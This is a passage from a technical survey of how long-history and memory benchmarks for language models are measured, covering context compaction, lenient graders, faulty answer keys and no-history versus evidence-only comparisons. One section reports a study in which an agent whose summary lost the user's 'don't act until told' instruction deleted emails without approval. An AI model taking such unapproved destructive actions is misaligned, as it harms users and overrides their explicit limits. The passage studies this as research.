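The deletion prompt matters for psychological tests. Kim and colleagues instruct the model to keep names, dates, preferences, opinions and experiences, and to treat greetings, small talk and "emotional filler without specific facts" as low in value. That is sensible for LoCoMo, whose questions are about facts. If the test concerns mood, a string of messages like "I'm fine, honestly, it's fine" may be the evidence, and a memory could lose nearly all of that evidence while keeping its factual score.

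### Counselling from notes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight*, built an automated counsellor that works from notes, as human counsellors do. They took client profiles and session goals from published case reports and had a language model write the conversations. The training set covers 1,400 clients with about six sessions each. After every session, the counselling model updates a client profile, a set of notes (observations, goals and homework) and a short summary of the sessions so far. It starts the next session from these texts, without the earlier transcripts.

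Wang and colleagues trained one small model, Llama 3 8B, to write the notes, plan the next session's goals and hold the session. They scored the notes separately against reference notes and got an F1 of 38.0. This score is based on shared words, so dropping an adjective can lower it as much as dropping the client's main fear.

Suppose a client explains in session two that her panic attacks come only after her mother phones, and the model's note reads "panic attacks continue". In session five the model, working only from the note, asks when the attacks happen. A rater who scores empathy and coherence marks the session down, although the model may have responded as well as possible given the note. The session score therefore measures both counselling and note-taking, so a model that writes good notes can outscore one that is better at talking to clients.

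The combined score is a fair measure of a finished product, since note-taking is part of a counsellor's job. To measure conversational skill separately, an evaluator could give every model the same notes, or give the same model the notes in one run and the transcripts in another. The second comparison would take little compute here, because an average client's transcripts total only 5,693 tokens, which fit even in an 8,000-token window.

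### Agents that outgrow their windows

An agent's log grows with every file, web page and error message it reads. The *harness*, the software that runs the model and its tools, has to keep this log within the context window. Most harnesses do this by compaction, which summarises the log. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually compact at 90 to 95% of the window, while *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes one that starts at half and another at 85%. The same model may therefore be working from a summary in one product and from the full log in another.

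Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, tested several ways of managing the log. Their 15 tasks resemble office work. In one, the agent collects exam details from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers lengthen the task by adding courses, emails and irrelevant announcements while the instructions stay the same. As the material grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96.0% to 14.7% and GPT-5.2 from 72.0% to 21.3%. At 128,000 tokens, the same models gave these results under different forms of management:

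| Management of the log | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (oldest text cut if the window overflows) | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Telling the model how much space remains | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Letting the model save notes to files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Letting the model call tools from code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

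Each figure is based on 75 runs, so compaction changed the number of successes by two in each column, a difference well within chance. GPT-5.2 and Gemini compacted only at 200,000 tokens, while their unmanaged runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000, so many runs probably finished without a summary. DeepSeek compacted at 100,000 tokens. Its average run grew nearly eightfold, from 191,000 to 1,476,000 tokens, and it had two more successes.

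Calling tools from code helped most for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. The model writes a short program that, for example, goes through every page of a product catalogue and returns only the matching items, so the pages never enter the log and need no summary. The gain depends on the implementation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% without code-based tool calling, 40.0% with the researchers' version and 49.3% with Anthropic's own.

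In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit for search agents, which look for obscure facts on the web. Ordinarily, the agent appends everything to its log and has to stop when the window is full. With ReSum, a separate model summarises the log at that point, and the agent continues from the question and the summary. The researchers ran one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, both ways on the BrowseComp test with different caps on its window.

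| Window | Tool calls allowed | Stop when full | Summarise and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 40 | 27.7% | 34.5% |
| 48,000 | 60 | 32.8% | 38.2% |
| 64,000 | 80 | 36.3% | 40.3% |
| 96,000 | 100 | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| 128,000 | 120 | 42.2% | 44.5% |

The gain shrank from 6.8 points to about two as the window grew, because fewer runs filled it. The choice of summariser mattered about as much as the method. Another agent, WebSailor-30B, scored 12.8% on BrowseComp without summaries, 12.2% with summaries from the general-purpose Qwen3-30B, 16.0% from a version of Qwen3-30B that the researchers had trained to summarise, and 18.8% from GPT-OSS-120B.

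ReSum compares a summary with giving up, so it can show that continuing is worthwhile but not how much the summary lost.

### The same task before and after compaction

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured that loss more directly in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks in web search, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped one successful run of each task at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had a model compress the log up to that point to about a tenth of its characters. A fixed agent then continued from the summary, with the files and the rest of the environment as they were when the run stopped. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

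The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models that wrote its summaries. It finished the most, 68.5%, with summaries by Claude Opus 5 and the fewest, 46.0%, with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. In some runs, the agent lacked information and repeated earlier work until it ran out of actions. In others, it stopped too early because the summary had turned a tentative finding into a settled one.

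The effect of the stopping point varied by type of task. In the last column, the agent had the half-finished files but no summary.

| Point of compaction | Search | Programming | Programming, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A poor summary does limited harm to a programming agent because the agent's progress is saved in the code. A search agent keeps its findings only in the log, so a summary can lose more of them the longer the agent has worked.

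The test probably overstates how much compaction hurts performance in ordinary use. The average programming log at the 25% point was 2,300 tokens long, so the summary had room for about 230, and no product would compact so early. The limit on actions also left no spare actions for rereading a file. Some of the failures would have happened without compaction, since a task solved three times can still fail on the fourth attempt. These factors don't explain the 22-point spread between the best and worst summarisers, because all of them worked under the same conditions.

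### Instructions that disappear

A task score can stay level while a summary drops the user's instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (about 37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). An evaluator who saw only the final inbox might conclude that the model ignores instructions.

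The researchers then placed 15 such instructions in logs of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Length caused a large part of the loss. On one dataset, the best summariser kept about 90% when the log was 10,000 tokens long, but retention fell as the log grew and the summaries stayed about the same size. Many of the long logs were unrelated conversations joined end to end, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an instruction from the first conversation as out of date, even though the instruction said it applied to the rest of the session.

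Results from real sessions look less alarming. In 44 recorded programming sessions between people and agents, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary kept 81% of 269 user requirements. Summaries dropped 6% of the statements about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out from the finished code what the user wanted built, but not that the user told it to leave some file untouched.

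In the same study, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules, including a ban on internet access. The summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. The benchmark score depends on whether the rebuilt program works, so these losses barely affect it. Users of a long-running assistant might care more about them than a few points of accuracy.

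### Shorter records of reasoning

Compaction can also change how a model works afterwards, even when it preserves the facts. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, stopped six open models partway through planning tasks and rewrote only their earlier reasoning, leaving the instructions, tool calls and results unchanged. In one case the rewrite cut 152 words to 41 and kept the open questions and the next step. Each model then continued once from its original reasoning and once from the shortened version.

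The later reasoning was shorter in 151 of 172 comparable pairs, typically by 20 to 50% depending on the model, although nobody had asked for brevity. The number of successful runs barely changed, from 165 to 166 of 174. In a side experiment with ten histories rewritten in several styles, every run succeeded, and the tersest style shortened later reasoning most. The models seem to imitate the style of their own past notes, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

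This near-perfect record depends on careful selection. Hristov discarded 14 of 72 histories, nine of them because the rewrite failed a faithfulness check that ordinary harnesses don't run. Rewording alone can also do harm. When Hristov paraphrased the reasoning at about its original length, later reasoning did not get shorter, and successful runs fell from 68 to 59 out of 69.

Shortening the reasoning in a model's history can change how the model behaves, which matters as much for evaluation as the space it saves. In a coding test, DeepSeek V4 Flash was given a finished program and a passing test result. Among its successful runs, it rechecked the program at length in 61% of those with the original reasoning and in none with the shortened reasoning. The check was unnecessary in these runs but would help on a task with a hidden error. Two agents whose summaries contain the same facts may therefore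 score differently because one summary is terser.

### Compaction in published agent scores

Laboratories differ in how much detail they publish about compaction. Salle and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a 29% improvement on an internal search evaluation just by deleting old tool results. DeepSeek's V3.2 report compares several compaction strategies for letting a model work beyond its context window, and the Kimi K2.5 report compares compaction with dividing the work among several agents.

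The report on *Avalon-M1* (2026), a model for teams of agents, describes a harness that first replaces old, long tool results with a marker. If the log keeps growing, the harness summarises the older part, keeps recent rounds whole and places the agent's original task above the summary. Agents can look up the full earlier text in a separate record. The report compares Avalon-M1 with single agents based on other companies' models, but those ran in a different harness, OpenCode, so any gap may partly reflect how the two harnesses handle long logs.

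Salle and colleagues found that compaction settings can change scores on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce machine-learning research. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it waited until 260,000 or more. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. When the small Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 stayed within its margin of error. The study covered three papers with two runs each, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. To compare published scores, a reader would still need to know the compaction threshold, the model that wrote the summaries and the number of compactions per run. At the 160,000-token threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times in an average run.

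## Test questions and graders as sources of error

A long-history score can be misleading even when the evidence reaches the model intact. A model can answer some questions by guessing, by recalling its training data or by reading only the last few messages, so a correct answer to one of these questions isn't evidence that it used the long history. Graders also make mistakes, as do the people and models that write the reference answers.

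### Answering without the text

Tests based on novels show the problem clearly because training data includes many novels and much commentary on them. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on roughly 100 questions from each of five such tests, once without any of the text and once with up to 10,000 tokens of retrieved passages. The scores are out of 100, and the human score for InfBench is an assumption.

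| Test | Chance | No text | Retrieved passages | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfBench, multiple choice | 25.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 | 100 |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| NoCha, public part | 50.0 | 80.2 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 23.9 | 64.3 |
| PRELUDE | 50.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |

GPT-4o scored only six points higher on InfBench with the passages than with no book at all. On NoCha and NarrativeQA, it did better without them. NoCha uses recently published books to prevent recall, but Yu and colleagues point out that newer models learn those books too.

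PRELUDE uses newly invented episodes so that models cannot have memorised the answers. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote episodes from the earlier lives of characters in 13 novels, and four annotators who knew the books labelled 795 episodes as consistent with the novel or contradicting it. In one episode, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studies an Indian medical text. The annotators rejected it because he never shows such expertise in the novel. Judging 88% of the episodes requires evidence from more than one part of the book.

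Even so, several strong models did worse when they received passages from the novel. The scores below average the F1 for the two labels.

| Model | No passages | 40 retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.5 | 61.3 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely more on what they already know and tend to ignore the text they receive. The scores for each label point to a different cause, at least for DeepSeek-R1. With the passages, its F1 rose from 53.4 to 66.9 on contradictory episodes but fell from 69.2 to 51.3 on consistent ones. It evidently used the passages but became too ready to treat minor details as contradictions. One passage can prove a contradiction, but a few passages cannot prove that a whole novel contains none. This explanation does not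 account for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F1 fell on both labels. The models never received the complete books, so the result applies only to retrieved excerpts.

A model choosing between two labels can also be right for a bad reason. On a subset of 100 episodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 68.7% correct without the book, but the researchers found that only 43% of the answers in its best run were both correct and properly reasoned. People got 82% correct, and 79% of their answers were both correct and properly reasoned.

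### Messages that need no history

A model is unlikely to have seen a private conversation in training, so recall of training data matters less in tests on personal histories. The more common problem is that a model can often answer the questions from the latest messages alone. Behnam and colleagues measured how often this happens in RealCompanion, which contains all 27,218 messages from ten people's relationships with an AI companion.

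One study drew a random sample of 1,169 user messages. For each one, a model proposed what the user was referring to, and a later step checked the proposal against the conversation and discarded it if the evidence did not support it. Forty messages, or 3.4%, needed something from outside the current thread. Excluding cases where the last ten messages already mention the subject lowers the share to 1.3%. A sweep of the other 11,369 user messages gave 3.2%, and a more conservative rereading of that sweep gave 1.7%. Three of the ten users never sent a message that needed the distant past. The checking step could remove a link to an earlier message but never add one, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

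Forty cases are too few for most comparisons, so Behnam and colleagues added 364 more, found by searching all the conversations. Across these 404 cases, the nearest earlier message needed for the reply was a median of 450 messages back, and the furthest was a median of 2,157 back. These distances explain why even the 128,000-token window described in the first section covered fewer than half of the cases. The last 1,000 messages held everything needed for 31% of the cases, and the last 10,000 did so for 95%.

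The researchers then checked how often a needed message was among the five most recent ones, or among the top five results of a keyword search (BM25).

| Five messages chosen by | All 1,477 items with a needed message | The 404 distant items |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 95.9% | 2.2% |
| Word search | 23.6% | 24.8% |

Recency's 95.9% must include credit for many of the 404 distant items, because finding a needed message for every one of the other 1,073 would give only 73%. Recency apparently gets this credit because the replies to those items also draw on a recent message, and finding one needed message is enough to count as a success. The score does not depend on the messages' content. When Behnam and colleagues replaced each item's needed messages with unrelated ones from the same distances back, recency scored 98.2%, against 97.9% before (both averaged by person).

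### Five versions of the same prompt

Behnam and colleagues tested how much context improves replies by having Gemini 3 Flash answer all 1,533 messages, both the random sample and the added cases, under five conditions. A second model compared each reply with a reference and scored it 2 if the substance matched, 1 if it partly matched and 0 otherwise.

| Text supplied with the user's message | Mean score (0–2) |
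|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.431 |
| The three preceding messages | 1.622 |
| The messages recorded as necessary | 1.763 |
| Ten messages found by word search | 1.426 |
| The ten preceding messages | 1.625 |

Replies written with no context earned 72% of the maximum score, and supplying ten search results did not improve on that. On the 404 distant items, however, replies written with the search results scored higher than those written with the ten preceding messages, 1.50 to 1.38 when averaged by person.

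The recorded messages produced the best replies, and it would be natural to credit memory for the improvement. The random sample shows why that would be wrong. There, moving from the three preceding messages to the recorded ones raised the mean score by 0.108. This average combines the gain on the 3.4% of messages that need memory, which was 0.125, with the gain on all the others, which was 0.107:

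0.034 × 0.125 + 0.966 × 0.107 ≈ 0.004 + 0.104 = 0.108

Messages that need no memory accounted for 96% of the improvement (0.104 of 0.108). They benefited because the recorded text includes parts of the current thread from more than three messages back. The procedure also generated each reference reply from the recorded messages alone, so a model that receives exactly those messages has a strong hint about which details to address.

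The 0.125 is an average over only 40 messages and could easily be too low. On 167 items where the reference reply depends on older messages, the gain was 0.455. If that figure applied to the whole 3.4%, memory would contribute about 0.015 (0.034 × 0.455), which is still only 13% of the total gain. Memory helps a good deal on messages that depend on older ones, but few do. A benchmark in which every question depends on the past avoids averaging in the messages that don't, but it can't show how a system behaves on that other 97%.

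### The effect of calling text a memory

When a message refers to nothing earlier, a companion can do harm by bringing up the past for no reason. Behnam and colleagues counted how often replies mentioned a past detail that the user's message had not supplied. This never happened when the model received no earlier messages. When the model received ten earlier messages found by search, under the heading "retrieved memories", 60.8% of replies to 120 messages that refer to nothing earlier mentioned such a detail. The rate was 50.8% when the same ten messages appeared under a neutral heading, "earlier messages from this chat". On the 404 messages that do need the past, the rates were 62.6% and 48.5%.

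The neutral version also put the messages back in chronological order, so the heading may not account for the whole difference of ten to fourteen points. Either way, two laboratories could retrieve identical text and get noticeably different scores because of how they present it.

Models were also poor at judging when a message needs memory of earlier ones. One model, shown a user's message and the three before it, identified 6 of the 40 messages that needed memory and wrongly flagged 40 others. A model given three retrieved messages did much better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions written for a test (an AUC of 0.80, against 0.53 on real messages). The wording of a test question usually shows that there is something to look up.

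### Rebuilding a person from the whole record

In another part of RealCompanion, three agent systems read each person's complete history and wrote a persona, a structured description of traits, habits and circumstances. Each system did this three times per person, and the researchers compared the results with a reference persona.

| System | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
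| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

High recall with low precision means that the systems recovered most of the reference persona and added a great deal to it. Behnam and colleagues conclude that the systems imagine more than people revealed, but their appendix gives a reason to doubt this for the longest histories. The pipeline that wrote the reference personas cut its evidence to the first 14,000 characters before one of the last steps, which is the truncation problem described in the second section. For the four people with the most messages, the pipeline had found support for 20, 18, 18 and 19 personality dimensions but kept only 4, 6, 3 and 2. The agents listed nearly all the dimensions and lost precision for most of them, although the pipeline had found support for 83 to 94% of these "extra" dimensions.

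It also created a false trend in which persona scores tended to fall as histories grew longer. The trend vanished when the researchers left out the affected categories. Scores for a second file, a profile of stated facts, instead rose with length for two of the systems, because the reference profiles filled up as the histories grew and left less room for extra entries. Scores on the Big Five personality traits, which do not have this problem, showed no significant trend with length. The systems matched the reference level in all three runs for 62 to 70% of the traits in the persona, and every miss was off by one level on a three-level scale.

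The three systems also didn't read the same text. Claude's harness automatically summarised a history when it came close to filling the context window. The second-longest history was about 620,000 tokens, and 23 of the 27 Claude agents assigned to it answered from a summary of 17,000 to 38,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol received that history whole in every call, and Gemini 3.8 Flash read it in pieces. The F1 scores for this person were 0.47 for Claude, 0.55 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the reference persona was too faulty for the gaps to show how much the summaries lowered Claude's score.

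### A grader without the question

BEAM grades answers with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and a model scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, used BEAM to test the effect of retrieving less. They ranked passages with BM25 for 1,100 questions and gave the top 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 to a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B. Going from ten passages to three reduced token use by 67.8% and lowered the mean score by 5.45 points, from 48.88 to 43.43. Going from ten passages to twenty raised it by 2.39 points.

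Discarding seven of the ten passages lowered the overall score by 5.45 points, but this figure combines two opposite effects. The score fell by 7.34 points on questions that the history can answer. It rose by 11.36 points on the 110 questions where the model should decline, about a tenth of the test, since a model with less text declines more readily. If half the questions had been of this second kind, discarding the passages would have raised the overall score by two points.

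Kim and Koch then examined the grading, in which GPT-4.1 mini checked each answer against one criterion at a time without seeing the question or the conversation. One question asked how many months lay between a March 2024 portfolio value and a December 2026 goal. The reference answer was about 30, but the rubric required the correct number, 33. Given three passages, the model answered 33 and scored 100. Given ten, it could not identify the starting month and scored zero. The mismatch did not affect these scores, but a grader that relied on the reference answer would have marked 33 wrong.

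In another case, the correct answer under the rubric was that the conversation contained no information about a particular design question. The model replied, "No information available," but the grader gave it zero because it read the criterion as requiring positive details. A grader that isn't given the user's question can easily misread such a criterion.

An AI reviewer checked 112 answers and disagreed with the scores on 37, but this does not establish a 33% error rate. The reviewer was not blinded to the hypothesis, searched only parts of each history and could not confirm or refute any of the 20 reference answers for questions the model should decline to answer. Kim and Koch built a replacement grader with access to the source conversation, but did not use it because it passed every check on only 22 of 31 trial cases. They calculate that changing the scores on as few as 22 questions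 could, in the worst case, erase the loss from using fewer passages. They conclude that the correctness of the answers remains unresolved, so the 5.45 points measure only benchmark credit.

Other teams grade the same benchmark differently. *HEAMS* (2026), which compares memory systems, supplies the question to its grader and counts any score of 0.5 or more as a pass. An answer that meets one of two criteria therefore earns half a point under one scheme and full credit under the other. Questions about the order of events need a separate formula:

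score = share of events named × (τ + 1) / 2

Here τ is a rank correlation, which is 1 for the right order and −1 for the exact reverse. An answer that names every event in reverse order scores zero, but a grader that only checks for each event would give it full marks. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) used such a grader at first and reports that this inflated its overall BEAM score by about four points.

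### Errors in the answer key

LoCoMo, the set of ten machine-written conversations from the previous section, has received the closest scrutiny. penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, found errors in the reference answers to 99 of 1,540 questions (6.4%). One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The car's name appears only in a search string that annotators used to find a stock photo. Another reference answer gives a Sunday as the date for "last Saturday". In 24 reference answers, a statement is attributed to the wrong speaker.

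An independent check for *LazyMem* (2026) found nearly the same rate: three experts reviewed the grading of 314 LoCoMo questions and found 19 wrong reference answers, or 6.1%. Penfieldlabs calculates that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6%. That ceiling assumes the grader strictly enforces the wrong answers, and lenient grading would raise it.

Some reference answers are merely incomplete. *Mnemosyne* (2025), which presents a memory system, reports that its developers reviewed several answers the grader had rejected and judged many of them valid. One described someone's character using sessions the annotators had not used. Developers have an interest in judging their own system's answers valid, but the complaint is plausible for any open question about a person, since different parts of a long record can support different good answers.

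RealCompanion's written questions had much worse problems at first. A model that had not helped to write them found a defect, such as an unsupported answer or a badly formed question, in 51.3% of them. The main cause was that the researchers, to protect the participants, had a model reword every message after the questions were written. This changed some facts, so a question might ask about a Tuesday when the message now mentioned a Wednesday. Repeated repairs reduced the defect rate to 3.8%. They also made the questions and messages share vocabulary again, which raised the proportion of needed messages that an unchanged word search found in its top five from 35.6% to 48.0%.

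Questions with no answer can be misgraded even when the key is right. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) describes a bug in a LoCoMo scoring program distributed with Mem0. The program marks every response wrong when the reference answer is empty, as it is for the 446 questions (22% of the benchmark) that call for a refusal. LoCoMo's standard rule instead awards the point whenever the model reports that no information is available, so a system that deletes the conversation would get full marks on these questions. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) leaves these questions out of its main results for this reason.

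### Lenient graders

Penfieldlabs also tested GPT-4o mini, the usual LoCoMo grader, by writing a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions. These answers were on the right topic but left out the required details, and the grader accepted 62.8% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

The grader's instructions explain much of this leniency. *Cognis* (2026) reproduces a widely copied prompt from Mem0's evaluation, which tells the grader to be generous and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. Small changes to such prompts have large effects. *Uni-Mem* (2026) regraded a competing system, Memory-R2, with a prompt modelled on Mem0's, and Memory-R2 scored 9.7 points lower than it had with its developers' prompt.

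Leniency towards vague answers does not affect all systems equally. Take two invented systems that each answer 40% of questions correctly. When the first lacks a detail, it gives a vague answer on the right topic, and the second gives a specific wrong one. With penfieldlabs' acceptance rates, and assuming that the grader accepts every correct answer, they score

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.63 ≈ 0.78  and  0.40 + 0.60 × 0.11 ≈ 0.47

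Summaries tend to keep the topic but lose the detail, so a lenient grader can hide much of the loss that the previous section described.

Scoring answers by the words they share with a reference avoids overly generous grading, but it penalises correct answers that are phrased differently. One LoCoMo question asks how many doctor's appointments a person had in March, and the reference answer is "2". *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports that a correct reply naming the two doctors received an F1 of only 7.7%. In the same paper, four models graded the same LongMemEval-S answers. The best system, MemLoc, stayed well ahead with scores from 66.8% to 70.0%, but the order of two lower-ranked systems depended on the grader. Memory-R1 beat MemoryAgent by 2.8 points when GPT-4o graded the answers and lost by 0.6 when GPT-5 did.

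Graders can also fail to apply the rubric at all. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged, so the verdicts should have flipped. The grader kept its original verdict for 83% of the answers written by one model and 68% of those by another. These conversations are not long histories, and the figures may not apply to other graders. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes more ordinary mistakes in grading agents' work. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 marked an answer as failing because it described the right filter but did not explicitly call it necessary.

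### When model graders are good enough

Several audits are more reassuring. *EvalMem* (2026) had three trained annotators label answers without knowing the verdicts of its grader, GPT-5 mini, and their agreed labels matched the grader's on 96.7% of answers. The four disagreements involved long answers that mixed the right value with outdated ones, answers that hedged and then guessed, and time spans worded differently. All three are likely to be common when the history is long and its facts change.

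Model graders agree less with people when they can give partial credit. *A-TMA* (2026) compared a person's labels with those of Llama 3.3 70B on 100 answers. With three labels (correct, partly correct and incorrect), the two agreed on 80% overall and on 72% of the LoCoMo answers. Merging the first two labels raised agreement to 93%. Similarly, RealCompanion's grader matched a human reader on 90.6% of replies when deciding whether a reply used a past detail, but on only 77.4% when scoring content from 0 to 2. The grader's content scores were usually harsher than the reader's, but both put the five context conditions in much the same order, with similar gaps, so the comparisons between conditions still hold.

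A grader can have a high agreement rate and still be biased in one direction. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of memory for text and images, compared its model grader with fixed rules on 12,234 answers that a program could check. The grader accepted wrong answers on 5.4% of items and rejected right ones on 1.0%, which inflates the average score by about 4.4 points.

An error of that size matters little when two systems are twenty points apart, but a great deal near the top of a benchmark, where scores are close. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) recounted two sets of LongMemEval-S results and found 479 and 475 correct answers out of 500. When the grader marked identical answers a second time, three verdicts changed, so random variation in grading alone could account for most of a four-answer lead.

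Simple checks can catch some defects before anyone runs the test. *Ground Truth First* (2026) gave a model the complete record, asked it all 220 questions and dropped the five it got wrong. It also ran a control with no memory, which exposes questions that can be answered without the history. The first check also removes sound questions that are too hard for the checking model.

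## Comparison conditions: no history, full history, evidence only

The most direct way to separate access from the target skill is to ask one model the same questions several times and change only the text it receives. The instructions, output limit and grader stay the same, so a consistent change in score has to come from the text. There are three standard conditions:

- In the *no-history condition*, the model receives the question and nothing from the record.
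- In the *full-history condition*, it receives the whole record.
- In the *evidence-only condition*, it receives just the passages that annotators marked as the evidence. Papers often call this the oracle, because a real system can't know in advance which passages matter.

A no-history score above chance means the model can guess some answers or already knows them. The gain from no history to full history measures how much the record helps the model. The gain from full history to the evidence-only condition estimates how much the model loses because the evidence sits inside a long text. Errors that remain in the evidence-only condition come from weak inference, a faulty answer key, grading mistakes or a passage that the annotators missed.

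Papers differ in how much text they count as evidence. In Hayashi and Shin's PersonaMem-v2 study, the evidence averages 1,780 characters. *LatentPress* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used LongMemEval's version, which supplies every session that contains evidence, including the irrelevant messages. Zhou and colleagues tested memory systems in which one stored item could cover a single message or a whole session, and they warn that an item drawn from the evidence may still lack the detail that the question needs. Larger units give the model more text to search, so evidence-only scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

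### Gain recovered

To compare delivery methods, Hayashi and Shin place each one on a scale set by the no-history and full-history scores:

gain recovered = (Acc − Acc_none) / (Acc_full − Acc_none)

Acc is the model's accuracy with the method being tested. A method scores 0 if it only matches the model's accuracy with no history, and 1 if it matches the accuracy with the full history. If a model scores 20.0% with no history, 43.3% with all of it and 40.6% with retrieved sentences, retrieval has recovered 20.6/23.3, or 0.88, of the gain. Raw accuracy would also include the 20% that the model gets without any history.

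A method can score above 1 because it can be more accurate than giving the model the full history. The ratio also becomes unstable when the full history helps only a little. On 30 questions about health, one model in the study got four right with no history, six with the full history and eleven with the evidence alone. The gain recovered with evidence only is 7/2, or 3.5, but one more correct answer in the full-history run would have cut it to 2.3, so it is best to report the three accuracies beside the ratio.

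### The PersonaMem-v2 study

Hayashi and Shin drew 180 four-option questions from PersonaMem-v2, at most one per simulated user. Thirty questions cover each of six types of preference: those that fit a stereotype of the user, those that go against it, neutral ones, therapy background, health conditions, and preferences that the user later asked the assistant to forget. GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered every question under every condition, and they had to pick a reply even when the text did not show which one was right. GPT-5.6-terra wrote the summaries below without seeing the questions.

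| Text supplied | Mean length (characters) | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0 | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Beginning of the history, 2,000 limit | 1,350 | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| End of the history, 2,000 limit | 1,716 | 25.6% | 30.6% |
| Summary, 2,000 limit | 2,113 | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| Retrieved sentences, 2,000 limit | 1,893 | 37.2% | 46.7% |
| **Evidence only** | 1,780 | 58.9% | 70.0% |
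| Beginning of the history, 8,000 limit | 7,473 | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| End of the history, 8,000 limit | 6,923 | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Summary, 8,000 limit | 8,649 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Retrieved sentences, 8,000 limit | 7,331 | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| First half of the history | 77,636 | 36.1% | 48.3% |
| **Full history** | 156,594 | 43.3% | 54.4% |

Both models scored 15.6 points higher with the evidence alone than with the full history, a difference of 28 questions. The 95% intervals run from 8.3 to 23.3 points for GPT-5.6-terra and from 7.2 to 23.9 for Claude. The evidence makes up about 1% of the full history, and adding the other 99% reduced each model's correct answers by roughly a quarter.

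Claude leads by 11.1 points both with the full history and with evidence only. Its lead doesn't come from finding more of the evidence, because it remains when neither model has to find anything. A ranking based on full histories alone could not show this.

Neither model comes close to 100% even when given the evidence. Xu and colleagues found that a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 49.0% of LongMemEval questions correctly from the evidence sessions alone. It got 94.6% on simple facts the user had stated in a single session, so most of its errors came from questions that need more than lookup, such as those that involve combining sessions or tracking updates. A better way of delivering the evidence would not remove these errors.

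At equal length, the choice of text made a large difference. With an 8,000-character limit, retrieval recovered 0.88 of GPT-5.6-terra's gain and all of Claude's, while the beginning of the history recovered 0.43 of GPT-5.6-terra's and 0.29 of Claude's. The first 8,000 characters contained the evidence for at most 6.7% of the questions. Summaries and retrieval did about equally well overall, but their results differed on individual questions. On the skincare question from the first section, both models chose the right reply when given retrieved sentences and the wrong one when given a summary, which focused on the user's interest in art.

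Retrieval at the 8,000 limit found at least one evidence sentence for 61% of the questions. Putting that share into the access formula, with Claude's scores for evidence only and no history, gives

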